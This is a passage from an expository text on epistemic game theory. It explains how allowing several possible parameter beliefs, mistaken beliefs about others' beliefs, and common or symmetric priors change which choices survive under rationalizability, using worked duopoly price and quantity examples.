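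The second argument gives economists a reason to want the assumption, but no evidence that players satisfy it. The first is convincing where there is evidence to share, such as records of past play, but weaker for strangers who know only the payoffs. Two drivers who must each pick a side of the road may have identical information, but many priors are consistent with it, and Aumann's argument doesn't determine which one they should share.

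Hanson (2006) considers what people believe about the origin of their priors. If two astronomers disagree about the size of the universe only because their priors differ, each must think that whatever produced his own prior tied it more closely to the truth. Neither can attribute the difference to ordinary genetic inheritance, which works the same way for both and doesn't depend on the size of the universe. Hanson concludes that people who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same prior. This doesn't rule out a player who thinks his own hunches about people are unusually good. Hédoin prefers to reinterpret the common prior as symmetric reasoning among the players. This is close to Perea's earlier suggestion that people guess others' beliefs by starting from their own.

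The table lists what each assumption adds to common belief in rationality, and which choices survive in three of the games above.

| Added assumption | Solution concept | Row's choices, three-by-three game | Player 3's choices, Brandenburger and Dekel's game | Matt's choices, bet on heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple hierarchy | Nash equilibrium | b | A | take the 1 |
| Symmetric hierarchy and one theory per choice | Canonical correlated equilibrium | b | A, B, C | take the 1 |
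| Symmetric hierarchy | Correlated equilibrium | b | A, B, C | take the 1, bet |
| None | Rationalizability, or a posteriori equilibrium | a, b, c | A, B, C | take the 1, bet |

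## Why do several possible beliefs about a parameter weaken correct beliefs?

In the games so far, the players knew each other's payoffs and could be wrong only about each other's choices and beliefs. But a firm rarely knows its rival's costs, and a bidder at an auction rarely knows what the object is worth to others. Economists model this by including a *parameter*, such as a cost, in each player's payoff function. Each player knows only his own parameter, so he needs a belief about the others' parameters, and the others can be wrong about that belief too.

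### A rival with an unknown cost

The following game is a numerical version of a duopoly from Battigalli (2003), *Rationalizability in infinite, dynamic games with incomplete information*. Two firms make the same good, and each decides how much to sell without seeing the other's decision. If they sell Q units in total, the price is 27 − Q. Both know that firm 1's cost is 6 per unit. Firm 2's cost is either 0 or 12 per unit, and only firm 2 knows which.

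If firm 1 expects firm 2 to sell q₂ on average, it expects to earn (21 − q₂ − q₁)q₁ from selling q₁, so its best quantity is (21 − q₂)/2. If firm 2 expects firm 1 to sell q₁ on average, it should sell (27 − q₁)/2 if its cost is 0 and (15 − q₁)/2 if its cost is 12. Firm 2's cost matters to firm 1 only because it affects how much firm 2 sells.

Van Sloun (2025), in *Rationalizability and Monotonocity in Games with Incomplete Information*, splits a player's belief in such a game into two parts. A *parameter belief* is a probability distribution over the other players' parameters, which here is given by the probability x that firm 2's cost is 12. A *choice belief* assigns one choice to each value that an opponent's parameter might have. For example, firm 1 may expect firm 2 to sell 10.5 if its cost is 0 and 4.5 if its cost is 12. If x is 1/4, firm 1 expects firm 2 to sell 3/4 × 10.5 + 1/4 × 4.5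 = 9 on average, so firm 1 should sell 6.

In general, with one opponent, the expected payoff of a choice c to a player with parameter θᵢ is

Σ f(θⱼ) · u(θᵢ, c, β(θⱼ)),

where the sum runs over the opponent's possible parameters θⱼ, f is the parameter belief, β is the choice belief and u is the player's payoff. Van Sloun lets parameters and choices vary continuously, so he has an integral in place of the sum. With several opponents, he multiplies the separate beliefs about them, which means that a player treats their parameters as independent.

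The last ingredient is a set Mᵢ of beliefs about the parameter that player i may hold. If M₁ contains 1/4 and 3/4, firm 1 holds one of these two beliefs, and firm 2 doesn't know which.

Firm 1 holds only one of the two beliefs. If it holds 1/4, it maximises its expected profit using 1/4, and 3/4 enters the calculation only as something firm 2 might think firm 1 believes. This differs from theories of *imprecise probability*, in which a person whose evidence is too weak to settle on one distribution may hold a whole set of them, and then needs a special decision rule, such as choosing the option with the best worst case.

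### Van Sloun's argument

Van Sloun's argument is that a player automatically thinks the others are right about his parameter belief when the set has one member, but not when it has several. It runs as follows for firm 1:

1. Firm 1 holds some parameter belief in M₁.
2. Firm 2 can't observe this belief, but it is certain that the belief is in M₁.
3. Firm 1 is certain of this, so it thinks that firm 2 considers only beliefs in M₁ possible.
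4. If M₁ has one member, firm 1 holds that belief and thinks that firm 2 ascribes that same belief to it. Firm 1 must therefore think that firm 2 is right.
5. If M₁ has several members, firm 1 may hold one of them and think that firm 2 ascribes another to it. Firm 1 then thinks that firm 2 is wrong.

We can work out what this does to firm 1's quantity. Write e for the quantity that firm 1 thinks firm 2 expects it to sell. Firm 2 will then sell 13.5 − e/2 if its cost is 0 and 7.5 − e/2 if its cost is 12, which averages 13.5 − 6x − e/2. Firm 1's best quantity is therefore

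q₁ = 3.75 + 3x + e/4.

If both firms take x as commonly known, firm 2 can work out what firm 1 will sell, so e equals q₁ and the formula gives q₁ = 5 + 4x, which is 6 when x is 1/4 and 8 when x is 3/4. Common belief in rationality is enough to imply this quantity, because every two further levels of reasoning shrink the range of quantities left for firm 1 to a quarter of its size. The table compares a firm 1 that thinks firm 2 is right about x with one that thinks firm 2 is wrong.

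| | Firm 2 right | Firm 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's probability that firm 2's cost is 12 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| What firm 1 thinks firm 2 takes this probability to be | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| What firm 1 thinks firm 2 expects it to sell | 6 | 8 |
| What firm 1 expects firm 2 to sell at cost 0 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| What firm 1 expects firm 2 to sell at cost 12 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| What firm 1 sells | 6 | 6.5 |

In the last column, firm 1 thinks that firm 2 takes 3/4 to be commonly known. It therefore thinks that firm 2 expects firm 1 to sell 8 and is limiting its output, so firm 1 can sell a little more than 6. If M₁ contained only 1/4 or only 3/4, firm 1 could not rationally sell 6.5 under common belief in rationality.

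The error in that column concerns only the parameter belief, which is how likely firm 1 considers each of the two costs. Firm 1 expects firm 2 to choose 9.5 or 3.5, depending on firm 2's cost, and thinks that firm 2 ascribes exactly this choice belief to it.

A set with several beliefs allows such errors but doesn't require them. Firm 1 can still hold the belief 1/4 and think that firm 2 knows this, as in the middle column. It can also be unsure which of the two beliefs firm 2 ascribes to it. Adding beliefs to the set adds belief hierarchies without removing any.

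Having only one possible belief about a parameter does not make beliefs about choices correct either. In the three-by-three game, each player's payoffs are known, so we can treat each parameter as having one possible value, which the players are certain of. Row can still expect d while believing that Column thinks Row expects f. Rationalizability therefore already relaxes the correct beliefs assumption for choices, and van Sloun also relaxes it for parameters by allowing several parameter beliefs.

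The argument depends on steps 2 and 3, which require the players to agree on the set. If M₁ has one member, this means assuming that firm 2 knows what firm 1 believes. Battigalli considers when such an assumption is plausible. If nature or an experimenter draws firm 2 at random from a population, and everyone knows that a quarter of the firms in it have a cost of 12, then 1/4 is the obvious probability for firm 1 to assign to that cost, and for firm 2 to expect firm 1 to assign. But if firm 2 is a particular company that wasn't drawn from a population, the firms have no common statistic on which to base their beliefs.

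Battigalli also argues that firms don't learn to play an equilibrium of the game in which firm 1 is unsure of firm 2's cost by meeting repeatedly. Firm 2's cost is the same every time they meet, so the most they can learn is to play an equilibrium of the game with the actual cost.

### Point rationalizability with parameters

Van Sloun adapts Bernheim's *point rationalizability* procedure to find which choices survive. Pᵢᵏ(θᵢ) denotes the choices player i has left after round k when his parameter is θᵢ.

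- At the start, Pᵢ⁰(θᵢ) contains all of player i's choices, for every value of θᵢ.
- In round k, a choice in Pᵢᵏ⁻¹(θᵢ) survives if it is the best of the choices there for some parameter belief in Mᵢ and some choice belief that names, for each parameter value θⱼ of each opponent j, a choice in Pⱼᵏ⁻¹(θⱼ).
- The point rationalizable choices for θᵢ are those that survive every round.

The procedure keeps a separate list of choices for each parameter value, because a quantity that makes sense for a firm with no costs may not make sense for a firm with high costs.

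It also implicitly allows players to be wrong about each other's parameter beliefs. Suppose a quantity survives for firm 1 because firm 1 might hold the belief 1/4 and expect firm 2 to sell 9.5 at cost 0. That 9.5 survived an earlier round because firm 2 might expect firm 1 to sell 8, and 8 survived because firm 1 might hold the belief 3/4. Each round requires *some* belief in M₁, which need not be the same in every round. The justification for firm 2's quantity can even differ with firm 2's cost, so firm 1 may think that a low-cost rival is right about firm 1's parameter belief and a high-cost rival is wrong.

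Mistakes about parameter beliefs don't always affect which choices survive. *Incomplete Information and Iterated Strict Dominance* (Bach and Perea, 2020) gives an example in which Alice and Bob each choose a colour to wear to a party, and both get 0 if the colours match. Otherwise, blue is worth 3 to Alice, red 2 and yellow 1. She can't remember whether red is worth 3 to Bob, yellow 2 and blue 1, or yellow is worth 3, blue 2 and red 1. Her parameter belief can assign any probabilities to these two cases.

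1. Each player's least favourite colour is never the best choice. Alice won't wear yellow, a Bob who likes red best won't wear blue, and a Bob who likes yellow best won't wear red.
2. Since Alice won't wear yellow, a Bob who likes yellow best can safely wear it.
3. Whatever his tastes, Bob won't wear blue, so Alice will.
4. A Bob who likes red best can therefore wear red.

Alice may think that Bob almost certainly prefers red, and that he thinks she believes the opposite. She still wears blue.

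Bach and Perea's procedure deletes strictly dominated choices separately for each payoff function a player might have. A player stops considering an opponent's choice only when it has been deleted for all of that opponent's possible payoff functions. If the choice survives for even one of them, a player whose beliefs about the parameter are unrestricted can assign that payoff function any probability. Bach and Perea prove that the procedure finds exactly the choices that are rational under common belief in rationality.

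Point rationalizability can be stricter, because a choice belief assigns one certain choice to each parameter value. In the game with rows T, M and B, raising M's payoff to 2 made it the best reply to an even split between L and R. But T is better against L and B is better against R, so M doesn't survive if Row must be certain of Column's choice. M can survive again if Row doesn't know a parameter, such as Column's cost. If he thinks that Column's two possible costs are equally likely, and that she chooses L with one and R with the other, his point belief adds up to an even split.

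Van Sloun uses point beliefs because they simplify the analysis and make the results easier to compare with equilibria in which nobody randomizes. The restriction makes no difference in the duopoly because firm 1's best quantity depends only on the average quantity it expects from firm 2. Battigalli also finds that point beliefs about the rival's output are enough in his version.

### Free, restricted or fixed beliefs

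Bach and Perea don't restrict beliefs about parameters, but an analyst often knows something about what the players could reasonably believe. In *Rationalization and Incomplete Information*, Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2003) add this knowledge as a collection Δ of explicit restrictions, which they assume the players commonly know. The restrictions concern *first-order* beliefs, meaning what a player believes about the others' parameters and choices. In a game where everyone chooses once, simultaneously, *Δ-rationalizability* repeatedly deletes pairs of a parameter value and a choice. It deletes a pair if the choice isn't optimal for that parameter value under any belief that meets the restrictions and gives probability zero to the pairs already deleted.

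The restrictions can be loose. In an example from *Interactive epistemology in games with payoff uncertainty* (Battigalli and Siniscalchi, 2007), the analyst assumes only that a player thinks one state is likelier than another and that everyone is certain of this. In the duopoly, such a restriction might be that firm 1 thinks a cost of 0 is likelier than a cost of 12. Firm 2 would then know that x is below 1/2, but not its exact value. Battigalli and Siniscalchi prove that for games with simultaneous choices, Δ-rationalizability captures exactly what follows from rationality, the restrictions, and common certainty of both.

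Van Sloun's sets Mᵢ are restrictions of the same kind, but they restrict only beliefs about parameters and leave players free to expect any choice at the outset. The parameter need not be a cost or a taste; in *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* (2025), it represents how deeply a player reasons. Restrictions on beliefs in that paper connect rationalizability with models of players who think only a few steps ahead.

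*Interim rationalizability* goes further and fixes each player's whole hierarchy of beliefs about parameters, but not his beliefs about choices. It then gives the choices that common belief in rationality allows under that hierarchy. Ely and Pęski proposed a version in which a player must treat his opponents' choices as independent given their types. Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris proposed one without this requirement.

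An analyst can fix a hierarchy that isn't correct. For example, suppose firm 1's belief is 1/4 and it thinks that firm 2 believes 3/4 is commonly known. With this hierarchy fixed, firm 1 would have to sell 6.5, but it would still think that firm 2 was wrong.

| Treatment of firm 1's parameter belief | What firm 1 can sell |
|---|---|
| Fixed hierarchy: both firms take 1/4 to be commonly known | 6 |
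| Fixed hierarchy: firm 1 holds 1/4 and thinks firm 2 takes 3/4 to be commonly known | 6.5 |
| Restricted to probabilities from 1/4 to 3/4 | 6 to 8 |
| Free | 5 to 9 |

The formula for q₁ gives the ranges in the last two rows. Firm 1 sells least when x is as low as possible and firm 1 thinks that firm 2 expects it to sell as little as possible. If x can't be below 1/4, the lowest quantity L satisfies L = 3.75 + 0.75 + L/4, so L = 6. The other limits follow in the same way, and van Sloun proves a general theorem about such limits.

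Bach and Perea point out that if we take every possible hierarchy of parameter beliefs, apply the version of interim rationalizability that allows correlation to each one, and pool the surviving choices, we get the same result as with free beliefs. Fixing a hierarchy is useful if the analyst has grounds for choosing one, but the result can depend on levels of belief for which nobody has evidence.

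A model in which firm 2 is unsure of firm 1's parameter belief needs several types of firm 1 with the same cost but different beliefs, and a belief for firm 2 about these types. If firm 1 doesn't know that belief, the model also needs several types of firm 2, and so on. Most applied models avoid this by giving each parameter value exactly one type. Battigalli and Siniscalchi point out that the entire belief hierarchy of a player without private information, such as firm 1, is then common knowledge. So a standard model of this duopoly would implicitly assume correct parameter beliefs.

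### Correct and symmetric beliefs about parameters

We can also allow several parameter beliefs and assume that each player thinks the others are right about its parameter beliefs. But we can't extend this assumption to the parameters themselves. Suppose firm 1 is unsure of firm 2's cost and thinks that firm 2 is right about what firm 1 believes. Then firm 1 thinks that firm 2 knows firm 1 is unsure, and therefore that firm 2 can't believe firm 1 is right about the cost.

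Bach and Perea prove this as a theorem. A player has no uncertainty about payoffs at any level of his belief hierarchy exactly when he thinks that his opponents are right about his payoff function and his beliefs about payoffs, that they believe the same of their own opponents, and that they share his beliefs about third players. If we want correct beliefs and unknown costs in the same game, the players can be right only about one another's *beliefs*.

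Perea (2025), in *Correct and Symmetric Beliefs with Incomplete Information*, does this with simple belief hierarchies. These again use one distribution for each player, repeated at every level, but the distribution is now over pairs of a choice and a payoff function. If such a hierarchy also satisfies common belief in rationality, the distributions form a *generalized Nash equilibrium*, in which every pair with positive probability contains a choice that is optimal for its payoff function, given the beliefs about the other players. In the duopoly, one such equilibrium assigns probability 3/4 to firm 2 having a cost of 0 and selling 10.5, probability 1/4 to firm 2 having a cost of 12 and selling 4.5, and probability 1 to firm 1 selling 6.

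Each x has one generalized Nash equilibrium, in which firm 1 sells 5 + 4x, so it sells 6.5 when x is 3/8. If M₁ contains every probability from 1/4 to 3/4, correct beliefs rule out 6.5 only for some beliefs of firm 1, including the belief that the probability is 1/4. Someone who sees firm 1 sell 6.5 can't tell whether it believes the probability is 3/8 and thinks firm 2 knows this, or believes the probability is 1/4 and thinks firm 2 is wrong about its belief.

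In *Generalized Nash equilibrium without common belief in rationality*, Bach and Perea (2020) prove that generalized Nash equilibria exist. They also give conditions for these equilibria that, like Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions for two players, neither use nor imply common belief in rationality.

Symmetric hierarchies are less demanding, and Perea shows that with common belief in rationality they lead to *Bayesian equilibrium*, Harsanyi's solution for games with unknown payoffs. Each type makes a choice that is optimal given its beliefs about the others' types and given how those types choose, and the beliefs come from a common prior. Bayesian equilibrium relates to generalized Nash equilibrium as correlated equilibrium relates to Nash equilibrium. It also has a canonical form, in which a player must always explain the same choice by an opponent with the same payoff function in the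 same way.

Suppose, for example, that firm 1 has read a confidential report on firm 2's factory. The report is equally likely to be good or bad news for firm 1, and both firms know how reliable it is. Firm 1 believes that firm 2's cost is 12 with probability 3/4 after good news and 1/4 after bad news. Firm 2 knows that the report exists but hasn't seen it. It believes that firm 1 got bad news with probability 3/4 if its own cost is 0, and with probability 1/4 if its own cost is 12.

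In the Bayesian equilibrium, firm 1 sells 6.2 after bad news and 7.8 after good news. We can check the first figure. If firm 2 has a cost of 0, it expects firm 1 to sell 0.75 × 6.2 + 0.25 × 7.8 = 6.6, and if it has a cost of 12, it expects 7.4. After bad news, firm 1 gives these two costs probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, so it thinks firm 2 expects 6.8 on average, and it sells 3.75 + 0.75 + 6.8/4 = 6.2. That is more than the 6 it would sell if firm 2 knew its belief, and less than the 6.5 it would sell if it thought firm 2 was certain that it held the other belief.

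Many authors define "Bayesian equilibrium" without requiring a common prior. Most work on whether Bayesian equilibria exist assumes one, but *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) does not. The definition matters here because the following result allows priors to differ. For games with simultaneous choices, Battigalli and Siniscalchi proved in 2003 that the Δ-rationalizable outcomes are exactly those that can occur in some Bayesian equilibrium consistent with the restrictions, if the analyst may use any types. This extends Brandenburger and Dekel's theorem about a posteriori equilibrium to games with unknown payoffs. Players in these equilibria are right about what each type would do, but they can be wrong about which types they face.

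In Battigalli's diagram of a duopoly, the outcomes possible under some commonly known parameter belief fill a parallelogram, while the rationalizable outcomes fill the whole rectangle around it. With the numbers above, suppose firm 1 is certain that firm 2's cost is 12 and that both firms take this to be commonly known. Firm 1 sells 9 and expects firm 2 to sell 3. In fact, firm 2's cost is 0, and firm 2 is certain that firm 1 knows this and will sell 5, so firm 2 sells 11. Under any commonly known parameter belief, a firm 2 with no costs would sell 9 when firm 1 sells 9. Because firm 2 sells 11 here, the price falls to 7, and firm 1 earns 9 instead of the 81 it expected.

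## How much larger does the set of surviving choices become?

In the duopoly, replacing a commonly known belief of 1/4 with a range from 1/4 to 3/4 let firm 1 sell anything from 6 to 8 units instead of only 6. More outputs survive because firm 1's own belief is less restricted and because firm 1 may think that firm 2 is wrong about that belief. To find out how much each reason contributes, we need the highest and lowest surviving choices. Van Sloun provides a method for finding them in games where players' choices push each other in a consistent direction.

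### Complements and substitutes

When a firm's rival raises its price, the firm gains customers and can usually raise its own price too. Choices are *strategic complements* if a player wants to choose more when he expects others to choose more. In the duopoly, a firm wants to sell less if it expects its rival to sell more, so the quantities are *strategic substitutes*.

Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer introduced both terms in *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1985). A firm is more aggressive when it charges less or sells more. Firms' choices are complements if a rival's aggression raises what a firm gains from being slightly more aggressive, and substitutes if it lowers that gain. Prices are complements when demand is linear, but quantities can be complements too, for example when a 1% rise in price always cuts sales by the same percentage.

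The definition concerns a player's gain from changing his own choice. Van Sloun's theorem relies on this gain, but his introduction describes complements as games in which a player is better off when an opponent chooses more. A game can fit that description without meeting the definition. If two neighbours pay for a flood wall, each is better off when the other pays more, but then has less reason to pay himself, so their payments are substitutes.

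Games with complements are easier to solve because, if we repeatedly delete strictly dominated choices, the highest choices left form an equilibrium, and so do the lowest. This is a 1990 theorem of Milgrom and Roberts. *Strategic complementarity in games* (Vives and Vravosinos, 2024) surveys it along with other results for known payoffs.

Measuring one player's choice backwards turns a two-player game with substitutes into one with complements. Suppose two firms choose how much to sell, and we describe firm 2 as choosing how much output to withhold. If firm 2 withholds more, firm 1 wants to sell more, and if firm 1 sells more, firm 2 wants to withhold more. This doesn't work with three quantity-setting firms, because at least two of them would be measured in the same direction, and their choices would still be substitutes.

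### Van Sloun's theorem

In van Sloun's model, each choice and each parameter is a number from an interval. A player's choice belief and parameter belief together give a probability distribution over what an opponent will choose. One distribution is *higher* than another if, for every number, it gives at least as much probability to choices at or above that number. Economists call this relation first-order stochastic dominance, and it applies to parameter beliefs too.

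The combined distribution can be higher even if neither the parameter belief nor the choice belief is. In one of van Sloun's examples, the opponent chooses 0.8 with probability 0.7, 0.5 with probability 0.2 and 0.3 with probability 0.1 under the first pair of beliefs. Under the second pair, she chooses 0.8 with probability 0.1, 0.5 with probability 0.2 and 0.2 with probability 0.7. The first distribution is higher, although neither pair has the higher parameter belief or the higher choice belief. Both beliefs can also be higher without the combined distribution being higher. If a player expects opponents with high parameters to make low choices, he will expect lower choices when he thinks high parameters are more likely.

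The theorem has four assumptions:

1. **Increasing differences.** The expected gain from switching to a higher choice never falls when the player's own parameter rises or when his distribution over the opponents' choices becomes higher.
2. **A single best choice.** Each combination of a parameter, a choice belief and a parameter belief makes exactly one choice optimal.
3. **No jumps.** If one pair of beliefs makes a low choice optimal and another makes a high choice optimal, some mixture of the two pairs makes any given choice in between optimal.
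4. **Extreme parameter beliefs.** The set Mᵢ of parameter beliefs that player i may hold contains one that is higher than all the others and one that is lower than all the others.

Under these assumptions, the choices that survive each round of point rationalizability form an interval for each parameter value, and both ends of the interval rise with the parameter, or at least never fall. The proof goes round by round. At the start, every choice is available for every parameter value, so the claim holds. Suppose it still holds after some number of rounds. The next round then works as follows:

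1. The highest choice belief expects each opponent to make the highest surviving choice for her parameter. Since that choice rises with the parameter, the highest parameter belief puts the most weight on high choices. These two beliefs together give a higher distribution than any other pair the player may hold.
2. By increasing differences, his best reply to this distribution is at least as high as his best reply to any other. It is therefore the top end of his new interval. The lowest choice belief and the lowest parameter belief give the bottom end in the same way.
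3. The third assumption fills in the choices between the two ends.
4. A higher parameter of his own also makes higher choices more attractive, so the new ends rise with his parameter too.

This is why the parameter beliefs between the two extremes don't affect the ends. Van Sloun concludes that the same choices survive if players learn something that changes the set of possible parameter beliefs but not its highest or lowest member.

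Filling the interval requires Mᵢ to contain the mixtures in the third step. If Mᵢ contained only its two extreme beliefs, the ends of the interval would stay the same, but there could be a gap between them.

### Two firms that set prices

Van Sloun's first example has two firms with similar products. Firm 1's profit is

(p₁ − t₁)(a − p₁ + p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the prices, t₁ is firm 1's cost per unit and the second bracket is the number of units it sells. Its best price is

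p₁ = (a + t₁ + expected p₂)/2,

so it raises its price by half of any increase it expects in its rival's. Firm 2's profit has the same form, and each firm knows only its own cost.

Suppose a is 10, costs range from 0 to 8, and the highest possible price is 30. Each parameter belief in van Sloun's set divides the probability between the lower and upper halves of the cost range and spreads it evenly within each half. The lowest belief puts all the probability on costs from 0 to 4, so the rival's mean cost is 2. The highest puts it all on costs from 4 to 8, so the mean is 6. The uniform belief gives a mean of 4.

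In the first round, firm 2 might charge anything from 0 to 30, so a firm 1 with a cost of 4 charges between 14/2 = 7 and 44/2 = 22. A firm 1 with cost t charges between 5 + t/2 and 20 + t/2. In the second round, the average price that firm 1 can expect from firm 2 therefore ranges from 5 + 2/2 = 6 to 20 + 6/2 = 23. Later rounds work the same way.

| Round | Average price firm 1 can expect from firm 2 | What firm 1 can charge if its cost is 4 |
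|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 30 | 7 to 22 |
| 2 | 6 to 23 | 10 to 18.5 |
| 3 | 9 to 19.5 | 11.5 to 16.75 |
| Limit | 12 to 16 | 13 to 15 |

Each round halves the distance between each end of the price range and its limit. In the limit, the lowest surviving price for a firm with cost t is L + t/2. This price must be the best reply to a rival who charges as little as possible and has a mean cost of 2, so L = (10 + L + 1)/2, which gives L = 11. The highest surviving price is U + t/2, where U = (10 + U + 3)/2, which gives U = 13. So a firm with cost t can charge anything from 11 + t/2 to 13 + t/2.

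The lowest and highest surviving prices rise linearly with cost, so a parameter belief affects them only through its mean. If Mᵢ contained every belief with a mean between 2 and 6, the range would still be 13 to 15. We couldn't get this from the theorem, because this larger set has no highest member. For example, it contains certainty that the cost is 6 and a belief that gives probability 3/4 to a cost of 8 and 1/4 to a cost of 0, but no belief higher than both. If the firms could hold any belief about costs, the mean could be anywhere from 0 to 8 and the range would be 12 to 16.

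### How much of the range comes from mistakes?

Van Sloun doesn't separate the causes of the range from 13 to 15, but we can do so with his model. Let m be firm 1's mean for firm 2's cost, and let n be firm 2's mean for firm 1's cost. Suppose first that both firms take both parameter beliefs to be commonly known. Each firm then charges half its own cost plus a fixed amount, which we can call c₁ for firm 1 and c₂ for firm 2. The best-reply formula gives

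c₁ = 5 + m/4 + c₂/2 and c₂ = 5 + n/4 + c₁/2,

so c₁ = 10 + m/3 + n/6. A firm 1 with a cost of 4 adds 2 to this, so it charges

p₁ = 12 + m/3 + n/6.

We can now relax the assumptions one at a time.

When both beliefs are uniform and commonly believed, and m = n = 4, the only surviving price is 12 + 4/3 + 4/6 = 14.

**Firm 2 may have any belief in the set.** Firm 1's belief is still uniform, and whatever firm 2 believes, both firms' beliefs are still commonly believed. The price is 12 + 4/3 + n/6, which rises from 13.67 when n is 2 to 14.33 when n is 6. Nobody thinks anyone is wrong about a parameter belief. The price varies only because firm 2 charges more if it expects firm 1 to have high costs.

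**Each firm may also think the other is wrong about parameter beliefs.** Firm 1's belief is still uniform, but firm 1 can now expect any surviving price from firm 2, so c₂ can be anywhere from 11 to 13. With m = 4, c₁ is 6 + c₂/2, which runs from 11.5 to 12.5, so firm 1 charges between 13.5 and 14.5.

**Firm 1's own belief may be any in the set.** This is van Sloun's case, and the range is 13 to 15.

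A mistake can lead firm 1 to charge 14.5. Suppose firm 1 has the uniform belief but thinks firm 2 believes it is common knowledge that each firm expects the other's cost to average 6. A firm 2 with cost t would then charge 13 + t/2. Firm 1 expects this price to average 15, so its best reply is (14 + 15)/2 = 14.5. If firm 2 still expected firm 1's cost to average 6 but knew that firm 1's belief was uniform, firm 2 would charge 14.67 on average, and firm 1 would charge only 14.33.

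We can also trace these ranges to levels of the belief hierarchy. Let m₁ be the mean that firm 1 expects for firm 2's cost. Let m₂ be the mean that firm 1 thinks firm 2 expects for firm 1's cost, let m₃ be the mean that firm 1 thinks firm 2 thinks firm 1 expects for firm 2's cost, and so on. If we substitute one best reply into the other again and again, we get

p₁ = 12 + m₁/4 + m₂/8 + m₃/16 + …

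*Expectations, Networks, and Conventions* (2020) applies the same idea to a larger class of coordination games in which best replies are linear. Equilibrium choices in these games are weighted averages of what people expect, what they expect others to expect, and so on.

Each mean can vary by 4, from 2 to 6, and the weights add up to 1/2, so the full range has a width of 2. If we know m₁, the remaining weights add up to 1/4, which leaves a width of 1. If both beliefs are also commonly believed, m₃, m₅ and all later odd levels must equal m₁. Only the even levels can still vary, and their weights add up to 1/6, which leaves a width of 0.67. Allowing for mistakes makes the range 50% wider, because firm 1 can think that firm 2 misjudges m₁.

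How much mistakes add depends on how strongly the firms respond to each other. Suppose each firm passes on a fraction b of any change it expects in the other's price, where b is less than 1. For an observer who knows firm 1's parameter belief, the possible prices cover a fraction b/(1 + b) of the widest range if beliefs are commonly believed, and a fraction b if mistakes are possible. In van Sloun's game b is 1/2, which gives a third and a half. The two shares would be 9% and 10% if b were 0.1, so mistakes would hardly matter, but 47% and 90% if b were 0.9.

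### Two firms that set quantities

In van Sloun's second example, the firms choose quantities q₁ and q₂, and firm 1's profit is

(a − θ₁(q₁ + q₂) − c)q₁.

Both firms have the same known cost c. The parameter θ₁ is firm 1's view of how steeply the price falls as total sales rise, and θ₂ is firm 2's view. The model treats each firm's view as fixed, like its cost, so a firm doesn't revise its view after learning the other's, even though both views are about the same market.

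Let a − c be 12, and let the slopes θ₁ and θ₂ range from 1 to 3. Firm 1's best quantity is then 6/θ₁ minus half of what it expects firm 2 to sell, or zero if that is negative. If θ₁ is 2, firm 1 sells 3 minus half of firm 2's expected quantity.

Firm 1 wants to sell less when its own slope is steeper or its rival sells more. The game therefore has decreasing differences, whereas van Sloun's first assumption, as worded, requires increasing differences. Since there are only two firms, we can fix this by reversing the scales for firm 2's quantity and firm 1's slope. The theorem then applies, but it pairs the top of one firm's range with the bottom of the other's. Firm 1 sells the most when it expects the lowest surviving quantities from firm 2 and thinks firm 2's slope is likely to be steep.

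The parameter beliefs again divide the probability between the two halves of the range and spread it evenly within each half. What matters now is the mean of 6/θ, which is what a firm would sell if it expected its rival to sell nothing. Write h₁ for firm 1's mean of this amount for firm 2, and h₂ for firm 2's mean for firm 1. Each can vary as follows:

- If the slope is certain to be between 1 and 2, the mean is 6 ln 2 = 4.16.
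- If it is certain to be between 2 and 3, the mean is 6 ln 1.5 = 2.43.
- Under the uniform belief, the mean is halfway between these, at 3.30.

If both beliefs are commonly believed, each firm sells 6/θ minus a fixed amount, d₁ for firm 1 and d₂ for firm 2. The amounts satisfy d₁ = (h₁ − d₂)/2 and d₂ = (h₂ − d₁)/2, so a firm 1 with a slope of 2 sells

q₁ = 3 − 2h₁/3 + h₂/3.

When both beliefs are uniform, firm 1 sells 3 − 3.30/3 = 1.90. If firm 1's belief stays uniform while h₂ ranges from 2.43 to 4.16, firm 1 sells between 1.61 and 2.19.

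The two remaining cases depend on the highest and lowest amounts that a firm can subtract, D and d. They satisfy D = (4.16 − d)/2 and d = (2.43 − D)/2, so D = 1.96 and d = 0.24. If firms may think each other wrong, a firm 1 with the uniform belief can expect firm 2 to subtract any amount d₂ between d and D. Firm 1 then sells 3 − 3.30/2 + d₂/2, between 1.47 and 2.33. If firm 1's own belief may also be any in the set, it sells between 3 − 1.96 = 1.04 and 3 − 0.24 = 2.76.

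| What the assumptions allow | Firm 1's price (cost 4) | Firm 1's quantity (slope 2) |
|---|---|---|
| One commonly believed uniform belief for each firm | 14 | 1.90 |
| Firm 2's belief may be any in the set, both beliefs commonly believed | 13.67 to 14.33 | 1.61 to 2.19 |
| Firms may also think each other wrong about parameter beliefs | 13.5 to 14.5 | 1.47 to 2.33 |
| Firm 1's own belief may also be any in the set | 13 to 15 | 1.04 to 2.76 |

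In both games, the range in the second row is a third as wide as the range in the last row, and the range in the third row is half as wide, because firms adjust their choices by half of any change they expect.

### What an observer can conclude

An observer who knows firm 1's parameter belief has to allow for more choices once firms may be wrong about each other's beliefs. If she knows that firm 1's belief is uniform and its cost is 4, and assumes that both firms' beliefs are commonly believed, she will rule out a price of 14.5. If she then sees firm 1 charge 14.5, she has to give up that assumption.

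Someone who knows only the set of possible beliefs would predict the same range of prices for firm 1 whether or not the firms can be mistaken. When both beliefs are commonly believed, firm 1's price, 12 + m/3 + n/6, rises continuously from 13 when both means are 2 to 15 when both are 6. This range already includes every price that firm 1 could charge because of a mistake. In games with complements, the highest surviving price is the best reply to a rival that has the highest parameter belief and also charges its highest surviving prices, so firm 1 can charge it without anyone being mistaken. The same reasoning applies to the lowest price.

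The same is true of the quantity game if the observer allows the two firms to hold different beliefs. Firm 1 sells 2.76 if it thinks firm 2's slope is steep, firm 2 thinks firm 1's slope is shallow, and both beliefs are commonly believed. If the observer assumed the firms had the same belief about each other, h₁ and h₂ would be equal and firm 1 would sell 3 − h₁/3, so she would expect only quantities from 1.61 to 2.19. In the price game, assuming equal beliefs would exclude nothing, because one extreme price occurs when both means are low and the other when both are high.

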